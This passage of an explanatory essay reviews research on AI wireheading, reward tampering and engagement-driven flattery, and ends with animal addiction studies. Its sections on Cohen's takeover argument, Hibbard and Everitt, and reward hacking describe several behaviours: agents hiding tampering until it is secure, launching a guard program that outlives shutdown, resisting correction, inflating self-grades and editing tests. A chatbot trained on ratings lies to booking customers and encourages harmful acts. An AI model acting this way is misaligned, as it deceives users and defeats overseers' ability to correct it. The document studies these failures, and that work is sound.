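The main remedy is to design agents that value the state of the world instead of what their sensors show. *Model-based Utility Functions*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2011), proposes an agent that learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores possible futures by what the model implies about the world. People value things this way all the time. Hibbard could neither see nor hear his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves,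 as his picture of the world represented them, and not about the sight or sound of them.

In one of his examples, a hidden switch takes a random position, keeps it for four steps, and then takes a random position again. The agent sees the switch through a sensor that it can override, and it scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it leaves the sensor alone, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent that scored points for matching the sensor would override it, because it could then make the sensor agree with every guess and average 1.

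Hibbard proved that his agent won't replace its goal with an easier one, assuming that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program and that it changes itself only for a definite gain. The agent scores every plan by its present goal, including a plan to adopt a new goal, and no change of goal can improve that score. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explained in the same way why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He foresees that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

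Tomasik (2014) tentatively attributes the difference to whether an agent judges a change by the code it has now or the code it will have afterwards. Suppose an agent considers rewriting its code so that it always reports the highest possible reward. The plan looks perfect by the code it will have afterwards but terrible by the code it has now, because the altered agent would stop working for the present goal. Tomasik also mentions having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

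*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the idea more exact with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decisions, the state of the world and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reward-based incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In an ordinary design, one such path runs from today's action, through the program that computes tomorrow's reward, to that reward. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible.

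*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) as a way to stop agents tampering with the reward function. The agent scores every predicted future with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the one it will have later. It could still tamper with the function's inputs, for instance by holding a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which Hibbard's agents are one attempt to solve.

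Even if both solutions work, the designer still has to specify the goal. Hibbard's example is an agent that scores 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to identify John Smith and his health in a model of the world that it built, and the designer's description might match nothing in that model or several things. Tomasik points out that even distinguishing a human being from inanimate matter takes a lot of common sense.

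The remedy also protects bad goals, because Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its goal applies to any goal. A kitchen robot that valued using cleaning fluid would have a reason to keep that goal, and perhaps to stop its owners from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing people from updating the reward function as tampering. An agent that never deludes itself is therefore not necessarily safe, and it may be harder to correct than one that wireheads and stops acting.

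Finally, it's unclear how to apply the remedy to today's language models. Tomasik's version needs one part that holds beliefs and another that evaluates outcomes, and the agent's actions must not be able to interfere with either. A neural network has no labelled place for its goal, so engineers can't simply instruct it to use its current goal.

### The message and what it stands for

If designers can't write the goal down, the agent will have to learn it from signals that people send. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that wireheading then becomes a problem again, because no observation can show the agent that a signal represents anything beyond the signal itself.

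Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Conversation, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera saw, and both explanations fit every observation so far. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent has reason to control what the camera sees instead of improving the world.

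The measure in this example is sound, since the box is always right. The problem is that any reward has to travel through some physical channel, and an agent that has to work out where its reward comes from will consider the channel as a possible source.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* discusses the six assumptions that lead from there to catastrophe, and how each might fail:

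1. The agent forms theories about an unfamiliar world at least as well as people do. Cohen argues that an agent could hardly outdo a human therapist without guessing at the causes of a patient's depression.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption by being pessimistic about the unknown.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward is whatever the camera sees. A chess program probably does have one, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess.
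4. It can test the two theories cheaply. A "myopic" agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, might find that an experiment uses up too much of its short future.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough different actions can probably manage it. Cohen thinks developers might break this assumption by sealing the agent and its human operator in a closed room until the task ends.
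6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the opponent is humanity.

Catastrophe follows because the agent can never make its reward completely safe. An asteroid might hit the camera, or people might unplug it, and using more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food, in order to build a fortress around its camera. If the agent won, humans would go extinct.

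The argument is valid, but some of its assumptions are more plausible than others. It's reasonable to expect a very capable agent to form good theories and plan well. Whether it can test its theories with little loss, and whether it lacks a bias against the camera theory, depend much more on its design. The step from a technical fault to extinction depends on the last two assumptions, which are plausible only for a machine far more capable than people at gaining and keeping power. In the essay, Cohen doesn't expect a human-level system to pose an existential risk by itself.

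In the same essay, Cohen puts the chance of survival at no more than 61 percent if such advanced AI arrives, based on personal guesses that are deliberately optimistic. Of those 61 points, 48 come from governments or other groups stopping dangerous systems, and 3 from developers being careful without any law. Only 10 come from the possibility that every dangerously capable agent built by careless developers happens to violate at least one of the argument's assumptions. Although the argument is a clear case of the technical account, Cohen places most of the hope for survival in institutions.

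### Would a wireheaded machine just stop?

One objection to treating wireheading as a catastrophic risk is that an agent with its reward fixed at the maximum might seem to have nothing left to do. Tomasik expects roughly this of simple learners, such as a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host raised a sharper version of the objection, that changing a line of its own code is much easier for an agent than taking over the world, so we should expect the agent to do that first.

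Cohen replied that the easy hack would be a poor plan, because people would notice and turn the agent off. In the earlier example, suppose that at each step after it tampers, an undefended agent has a 10 percent chance of being caught and receiving no further reward. Tampering is then worth about 5.3 instead of 10, well below the 8 for honest work. An agent that understood this would do the task until it could tamper securely, so its owners could infer very little from its good behaviour before then. After tampering, it would put its resources into staying secure.

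Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They let the world read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program was a "simpleton" that always received zero reward. With the delusion box, the intact agent could have a reward of 1 at every step, so maximising reward was the same task as keeping its program intact. The reward maximiser doesn't have to blind itself to use the box, so it can keep watching for threats. Their argument covers one artificial case, but they think the lesson is more general.

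Switching the agent off may not stop it. Cohen's essay describes an agent that secretly starts a second program solely to guard the agent's reward, and this program would keep running after people unplugged the agent. Cohen is also sceptical about using other advanced AI systems as guards. If they also maximise a reward, the rogue agent can offer to keep theirs at the maximum as well, and they would have no reason to refuse.

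The two sides largely describe different kinds of systems. A system that doesn't plan, or that cares only about the next few moments, would probably get stuck, and one whose tampering cuts it off from the world might too. The dangerous case requires an agent that plans over a long period and can foresee people interfering with it. Most language models today receive rewards only during training, so a deployed model usually has no rewards to defend. That protection would weaken if companies kept training their agents during deployment, and Cohen expects continual learning to be very useful for advanced systems.

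### Does training produce agents that want reward?

The argument so far assumes that the agent's goal is reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that training need not produce such an agent. During reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to a good result. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If picking up rubbish earns reward, the network may acquire habits of noticing rubbish and putting it in the bin. This process does not require the network to represent the reward, let alone value it above everything else.

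Fin, one of the podcast's hosts, compared training to dog breeding. Suppose a breeder always breeds from the dog in each litter that does a task best. After many generations the dogs may be excellent at the task, but none of them knows about the selection or wants to be selected. A trained system might likewise have no interest in the number that shaped it, and might even avoid tampering with that number because doing so would interfere with its work on the rubbish.

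Cohen's main reply concerns tasks whose goal the agent has to discover. For example, an agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to experiment early on, work out what raises the score, and then do more of that. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that has learned this strategy for games could use it elsewhere. Cohen accepts that a system that only plays chess doesn't need it.

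The reply shows that a generally capable agent must be able to use a score as evidence of what it should do. I don't think it shows that the agent will choose the score over the task when the two conflict. People also learn new games from the score, but most know that writing a higher number on the scoreboard isn't winning. Cohen would answer that an artificial agent has no such understanding unless its designers build it in, and that everything it has observed is consistent with either the score or the task being the goal. Experiments are needed to find out which interpretation training favours.

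Turner and Cohen also disagree about what the human case shows. People learn partly through reward signals in the brain, yet few devote their lives to maximising those signals. Turner's side treats this as evidence that reinforcement can produce other goals. Cohen replies that evolution built in many human desires, such as sexual attraction, so people are not pure reinforcement learners and the comparison fails. Inborn drives weaken the analogy, but they don't prove that a system without them would value reward for its own sake.

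Turner's objection applies best to networks that training shapes directly. Some other agents predict the reward that each plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction, so reward is their target by design. The objection is also weaker for language models, which are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen a tendency to seek reward that is already present. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

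### What trained models do

Africa and Ting's experiment, introduced in the first section, tests what training does when a model fully controls its own reward. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B summarised news articles, judged whether film reviews were positive, and did single-digit arithmetic. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the model produced an answer and an outside measure set its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

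The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controlled. The near-perfect reward reported earlier for very inaccurate summaries went to Llama in the selfgrade condition. Accuracy here means how closely a summary's wording matched a reference summary. Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation but not the models' ordinary overconfidence.

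Self-graded models overrated their answers by only about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries. In the honest condition, models did not overrate themselves much on film reviews or arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, and sometimes underrated themselves. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed reward for a high grade is more attractive when the model can't tell how good its work is. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to tamper without abandoning the task. This is consistent with the lemma, though the lemma alone gives no reason to expect it, because writing a good answer doesn't lower the reward when the reward depends only on the grade.

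These results confirm the incentive in a very easy case, where the models could tamper by writing a single number. An agent outside the laboratory would usually have to find and break into something. The experiment also fits Turner's view. Each time a model gave itself a high grade, the training algorithm made high grades more likely, and it would have done so whether or not the model had any notion of reward. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't set the reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys them.

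Larger models also exploit the measures used to score them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026), a survey, sorts this behaviour into four levels. At the lowest, models pad their answers or flatter the user because evaluators tend to like it. At the second, they take shortcuts in their reasoning, such as guessing a correct answer and inventing a justification. At the third, they exploit the weaknesses of a particular judge. At the highest, they change the tests, logs or tools that produce the score, which is machine wireheading in the strict sense. The survey also reports evidence that models that practise harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive people and try to get round oversight.

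Much of this is cheating to appear to have done the task, which is different from valuing the score for itself. A coding model that writes the expected outputs into its program, instead of solving the problem, hasn't touched the reward signal. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic led a Claude model through a series of increasingly serious temptations, ending with a chance to edit its own reward function, which it did in well under 1 percent of roughly 33,000 trials. But that model is old, and its restraint is weak evidence about agents that work for longer and with more freedom. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

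Such behaviour resembles score-seeking more than padding an answer does, but the motive remains uncertain. An agent may study the scoring because it values a high score, because it wants to complete the task and treats the scoring rules as instructions, or because a high score serves some other goal. Its written reasoning may not reveal which, since a model can use "reward" loosely to mean doing well. A better test would offer the agent a choice between finishing the task without reward and receiving the reward with the task undone. If agents reliably took the reward across many different tasks, though nobody had told or trained them to value it, Turner's objection would be much weaker. If they finished the task, the lemma would still be true, but it would describe an agent that ordinary training doesn't produce.

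## How AI systems learn to act on human pleasure and attention

For a video feed or a chatbot, part of the machinery that produces the reward is a person, who clicks, keeps watching or presses a thumbs-up button. Engagement optimisation can therefore become a loop:

1. A company chooses a score, such as clicks, minutes of use or ratings, and trains a system to raise it.
2. The system's outputs change the user a little. A month of cookery videos may make someone keener on cooking, and a month of praise may make them expect praise.
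3. The changed user clicks more, stays longer or gives higher ratings.
4. Training makes the outputs that led to those higher scores more common, whether they served the user's existing wishes or replaced them with new ones.

The second step can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having a concept of manipulation. The clearest demonstrations of the whole loop are simulations, while experiments with real people mostly test one step at a time.

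### When it pays to change someone's tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated the loop for political news. One of their simulated readers clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Seeing right-wing articles makes this reader more partisan, and so more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

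Suppose, for illustration, that an app shows this reader one article per visit for 30 visits, and that each right-wing article raises the chance of a click on later left-wing ones by 5 percentage points. Two systems would behave very differently:

- A system that plans for a single visit compares 0.4 with 0.1 and always shows a left-wing article. Over 30 visits it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks.
- A system that plans for all 30 visits can show seven right-wing articles first, which earn only 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 clicks but push the reader to the ceiling. The other 23 visits earn 23 × 0.75 = 17.25, for a total of about 18.

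Showing the first right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click but adds 0.05 of a click to every later visit, so six more visits make up the loss. The single-visit system can't gain from this because its score counts only the current visit, though it might still change the reader by accident. If the company tests several single-visit systems and keeps whichever gets the most use over a month, it will favour systems that change readers in ways that increase use, even though none of them plans ahead.

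Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five such readers with a standard trial-and-error method that estimates how much future reward each choice will bring. With partisan readers, it first identified which side the reader was on, then showed mainly articles from the opposite side, and used roughly the second half of the 30 recommendations for articles the reader now clicked more often. It did the same with partisan readers who weren't in its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist reader, whose tastes it couldn't usefully shift.

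They call this "user tampering", and say a recommender exploits it if it makes a choice that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This differs from tampering with a reward function, because the function still counts clicks correctly and only the reader changes. Everitt's remedy from the previous section, scoring the future with today's reward function, therefore doesn't directly apply. A designer could instead score recommendations against a model of the reader's current tastes, but a reader who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting articles chosen for their old tastes.

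The simulation shows that a recommender can learn this strategy, but it is much weaker evidence of how often real ones do. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into their simulated readers, based on a simplified version of findings from social media research. They also found that tampering was hardly necessary, since a crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the visits and then staying with the most successful one. Training still produced tampering every time they repeated it.

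Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how a company might notice such a change before releasing a system. In their simulation, users drift towards tastes that the feed seems likely to satisfy, and users with certain tastes are easier to please because they choose more predictably. Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders by the engagement they got over ten steps. They then scored the same choices by the tastes users had at the start, and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

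| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans many steps, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored highest on engagement, the figure a company would normally see, but its users ended up with things that were worthless by their original tastes. The one-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction but less far, so planning less far ahead reduces the problem without removing it. The penalty worked well but lowered engagement by about 30 percent.

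Original tastes are a questionable standard, since people often have good reasons for changing their minds, and Carroll and colleagues don't want feeds that freeze anyone's preferences. They also chose a setting in which a long-term planner would gain from manipulation, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. Engineers can still use the comparison to find feeds that deserve a closer look, such as one that beats others on engagement but does much worse than them on every other measure of what its users value.

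### Flattery from feedback

A chatbot that learns from ratings can raise its score within a single conversation by telling people what they want to hear. This requires no long-term plan, because most people already like flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Earlier safety training had made this small model behave well in nearly all their scenarios. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was encouraging simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or commit violence to do so. As a booking assistant, it told customers that failed bookings had gone through, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

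Few real clients would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which only 2 percent of users rated it highly. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model. An average over all users is a poor way to find this kind of harm, because nearly all of them get appropriate advice.

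The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but when it stopped the booking assistant from lying, the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking.

These experiments used an old, small model and no real users. They also leave open whether planning ahead increases harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found no clear increase when they extended the planning to ten steps, which they attribute to unstable training. In most of their scenarios, the model exploited tastes that users already had. In the one where it changed what users did, it persuaded undecided users to make harmful choices that improved their mood for later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

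A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

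OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for why an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to follow the users' response. In an earlier statement, copied into the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The explanation is OpenAI's early assessment of several changes made together, and the company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

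Flattery also changes people in ways that could reinforce it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In a live experiment, participants talked with a model about a real conflict from their past. Flattery made them more certain that they had been right, less willing to make amends, and more trusting of the model. People who trust a flattering model more may use it more often and rate it more highly.

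*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that AI systems learn flattery from human feedback. It examined three large collections of human judgments used in training. People chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the margin grew to 23.4 points when the user was in the wrong on a moral or personal matter. In a collection designed to sample diverse values across five countries, it was slightly negative. The risk that feedback teaches flattery therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

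Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery after each training stage in three small open models. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already scored at least 92 percent as high for flattery as they did after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, from 82 to 94 percent on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Because developers take some of their example answers from existing models, flattery might also pass from one model to the next.

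Neither study trained a model on live ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did and Williams and colleagues simulated. The results are consistent if models learn flattery early, from examples, and careless use of feedback then amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that flattery can increase without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A company that gives its chatbot a memory for good reasons may therefore also be giving it information about what each user would like to hear.

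### What regular use does to people

Time spent is a poor guide to whether any of this harms users. People can spend hours on something they barely enjoy, or a few minutes on something that matters to them. Heavy users also differ from light users before they start, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of use.

The largest early experiment on ChatGPT shows both problems. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. According to the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants earned $100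 and the researchers registered their questions in advance.

People who spent more time using ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, after adjusting for their starting scores. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 for dependence on a five-point scale. Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the longer use. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole group, but without a comparison group that didn't use chatbots, the study can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

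The comparison between voices is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to them. Users of the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text users. For the same amount of use, they were less dependent on it than text users, though the advantage of the voices shrank with heavy use. A more engaging design thus increased use without producing the dependence one might expect. Participants also used the chatbot strikingly little. They were asked to use it for five minutes a day and averaged 5.3, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

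Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the loop. They altered a model's internal activations to create five versions that differed in how much they encouraged a relationship with the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

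Warm versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Meanwhile, users of the warm versions grew more attached. They felt 6 points sadder than users of the cold versions when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their mood was slightly better straight after talking, but their emotional and social health was no better. The change in what people wanted is the second step of the loop, observed here in a randomized experiment on people. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

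Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting separating from liking, as Berridge found in rats. They classify 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that attachment rose while enjoyment fell. But they estimate one additional case for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points, so roughly a fifth of people with the cold versions must have fitted the pattern too. Some of these cases are probably ordinary fluctuation in weekly ratings. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also a loose measure of wanting, and it rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

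Enjoyment and attachment both peaked with a moderately warm model, and people found the most intense version off-putting. This fits poorly with the technical account, which predicts more compulsive use as a stimulus gets stronger. However, an overfamiliar chatbot is hardly a stronger pleasure in the way a stronger electrical current might be. A company that tuned warmth by user ratings would easily find the peak. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of warmth.

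A chatbot may also compete with human contact that would do more for its user. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

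Other studies have found benefits from AI companions. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness app improved students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it. The review also questions a trial that matches UBC's description, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions. One of the UBC researchers also pointed out that a lonely student on a campus full of other students is better placed to find company than a housebound pensioner.

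The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those still deeply involved at the end spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The link between early use and later wellbeing was tiny, at most 0.03 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of use, and was explained entirely by continued use. The study measured later chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so loneliness could just as easily have led to the use as resulted from it. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out, and a quarter of those who remained had stopped using the app.

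All this evidence concerns conversation, and it may not transfer to feeds of AI-generated video, which none of these trials tested. An ordinary recommender can only choose among existing videos, whereas a generator could vary the faces, pace and plot for one viewer and keep whatever held their attention. Because a generator can supply material for any taste, it would remove one of the incentives for shifting tastes that Carroll and colleagues describe, which is that some tastes have too little material. The incentive to make people more predictable would remain. The appeal of Kirk's warm chatbots faded, which suggests that a useful trial would measure whether endless fresh material prevents that decline, and whether people given such a feed enjoy it more or merely watch it longer.

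### An AI told to make people happy

Nick Bostrom described an extreme case of this kind of optimisation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a vastly capable AI with the final goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, if that were the most efficient method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the general failure "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. Several assumptions must hold for this failure to lead to the outcome Bostrom described.

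The electrode scenario requires an AI whose goal is human pleasure itself, an agent that, like Hibbard's, values the real state of the world. If the AI's reward depended instead on ratings or smiles, faking the ratings or the video of the smiles would be easier than operating on eight billion people, and the result would be machine wireheading.

The AI's goal must also give no significant weight to anything except human pleasure. Even a modest weight on consent, or on people running their own lives, could rule out implanting the electrodes. To make the electrodes work, the AI would need to understand the brain far better than today's surgeons do. It must also be able to act against the wishes of nearly everyone, or change those wishes first, and it must do so before people notice a smaller version of the same mistake. OpenAI's flattering update reached a very large number of people, but the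 company could withdraw it within days.

Current language models are much less likely to make the simple mistake often imagined in older discussions, where a machine took "happy" literally because its designers had to define the word in code. Developers can give a current model instructions in ordinary language, and it can explain why forced brain stimulation is not what people mean by making them happy.

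Bostrom's AI may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. Evidence on flattery suggests that much weaker systems have the same gap. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy when it released the update. In Williams and colleagues' therapy scenario, other language models could readily recognise the harmful conversations. When the trained model was allowed to reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its encouragement as being for the user's own good.

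A system that understands what people want will protect them only if training rewards it for acting on that understanding. Developers can use one model to judge another's responses, as Williams and colleagues did with their filters, and stronger judges than theirs would probably catch more harmful ones. But the judge has to overrule the user's rating when the user is pleased with a harmful response. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025, when some testers had doubts about a model that users rated well, and the company sided with the ratings.

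## Why the same pleasure captures some people and not others

Kirk and colleagues classified about a quarter of the people in their month-long chatbot trial as showing signs of dependency, though the others used the same software. Drugs also make only some of their users dependent. The social account attributes most of this difference between users to how they live. Its best evidence comes from studies of drug use in caged animals, soldiers and whole populations.

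### Alone with the drug

In 1976, Chris-Ellyn Johanson and colleagues let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with a stimulant for 23 hours a day. According to passages that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, most of the monkeys with access to cocaine or one of three amphetamines died within five days, and only one lasted more than 15. Diethylpropion, a milder stimulant used for weight loss, was less deadly. Three of the five monkeys on it were alive when the experiment ended after about a month, although two of them took large amounts.

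Some animals settled into a routine. One monkey ate little at first, but its appetite was back to normal by the thirteenth day, and its drug intake varied but did not climb. Another never again ate more than a fifth of its usual food and probably starved. Stimulants suppress appetite and sleep and strain the heart, so the deaths reflect how toxic the drugs are as well as how much the monkeys wanted them.

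The type of drug mattered, as the technical account predicts. In a comparable experiment in 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise found that 90 percent of rats with unlimited access to cocaine died within a month, compared with 36 percent of rats with unlimited access to heroin. But an animal alone in a cage with a lever has almost nothing else to do. The neuroscientist in the published dialogue *From concepts to treatment* asks whether drug use in such conditions shows compulsion or is just what we should expect from an animal without alternatives.

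### Rat Park

In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University housed some rats alone in cages not much bigger than a shoebox, out of sight of their neighbours. Other rats, of both sexes, lived together in "Rat Park", an enclosure of nearly nine square metres with boxes, tubes and a climbing pole. Gage and Sumnall, in *Rat Park*, describe the three studies that followed, in which both groups could choose between water and a drink containing morphine.

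The first study, from 1978, began with 32 rats. For 57 days they had only morphine solution to drink, except on four days when they could choose water. They then went through three-day cycles of no fluid, morphine only and water only, with occasional days of choice. On these later choice days, the isolated rats drank more morphine than the rats housed together in Rat Park. But while morphine was the only drink, the Rat Park rats had drunk more of it, about 18.6 milligrams each compared with 13.3 for the isolated rats. The heaviest users were the isolated females, but only two of them were left after several deaths.

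In the second study, Alexander's team gave 36 rats that had never had morphine a morphine drink, which the team made sweeter and weaker in steps. Housing made little difference until the drink contained 10 percent sugar, and it made the most difference when the drink contained the least morphine. The isolated rats may have wanted the sugar as much as the drug.

The third study, from 1981, is the most useful for the social account. Half of its 32 rats moved from one kind of housing to the other at 65 days old. Rats that had company at the time of the test drank less morphine, wherever they had grown up. If people respond the same way, better circumstances could help even those who had a bad start.

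Gage and Sumnall point out serious flaws in the Rat Park experiments. The researchers weighed the isolated rats' bottles, but in Rat Park a light beam and a counter recorded each drop, so an unnoticed leak in the small cages would have looked like morphine use. The papers also don't explain what happened when the rats in Rat Park had pups. Attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. In 1976 Hill and Powell had found that housing made no difference to morphine consumption, and that rats in the richer environment drank more cocaine. In a 1989 study, isolated rats quickly learned to press a lever for cocaine, while rats housed with others often didn't learn to. When Petrie repeated the sweetened-morphine study in 1996, the isolated rats drank much less morphine than Alexander's had, perhaps because the strain of rat had changed.

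According to a 2019 handbook chapter published by Taylor & Francis, Alexander's team thought their sociable rats probably avoided morphine because being drugged would have caused them trouble with the other rats. Nobody has proved this. But if it's right, company protects partly because intoxication causes trouble with others, and not only because company is pleasant.

### What rats choose

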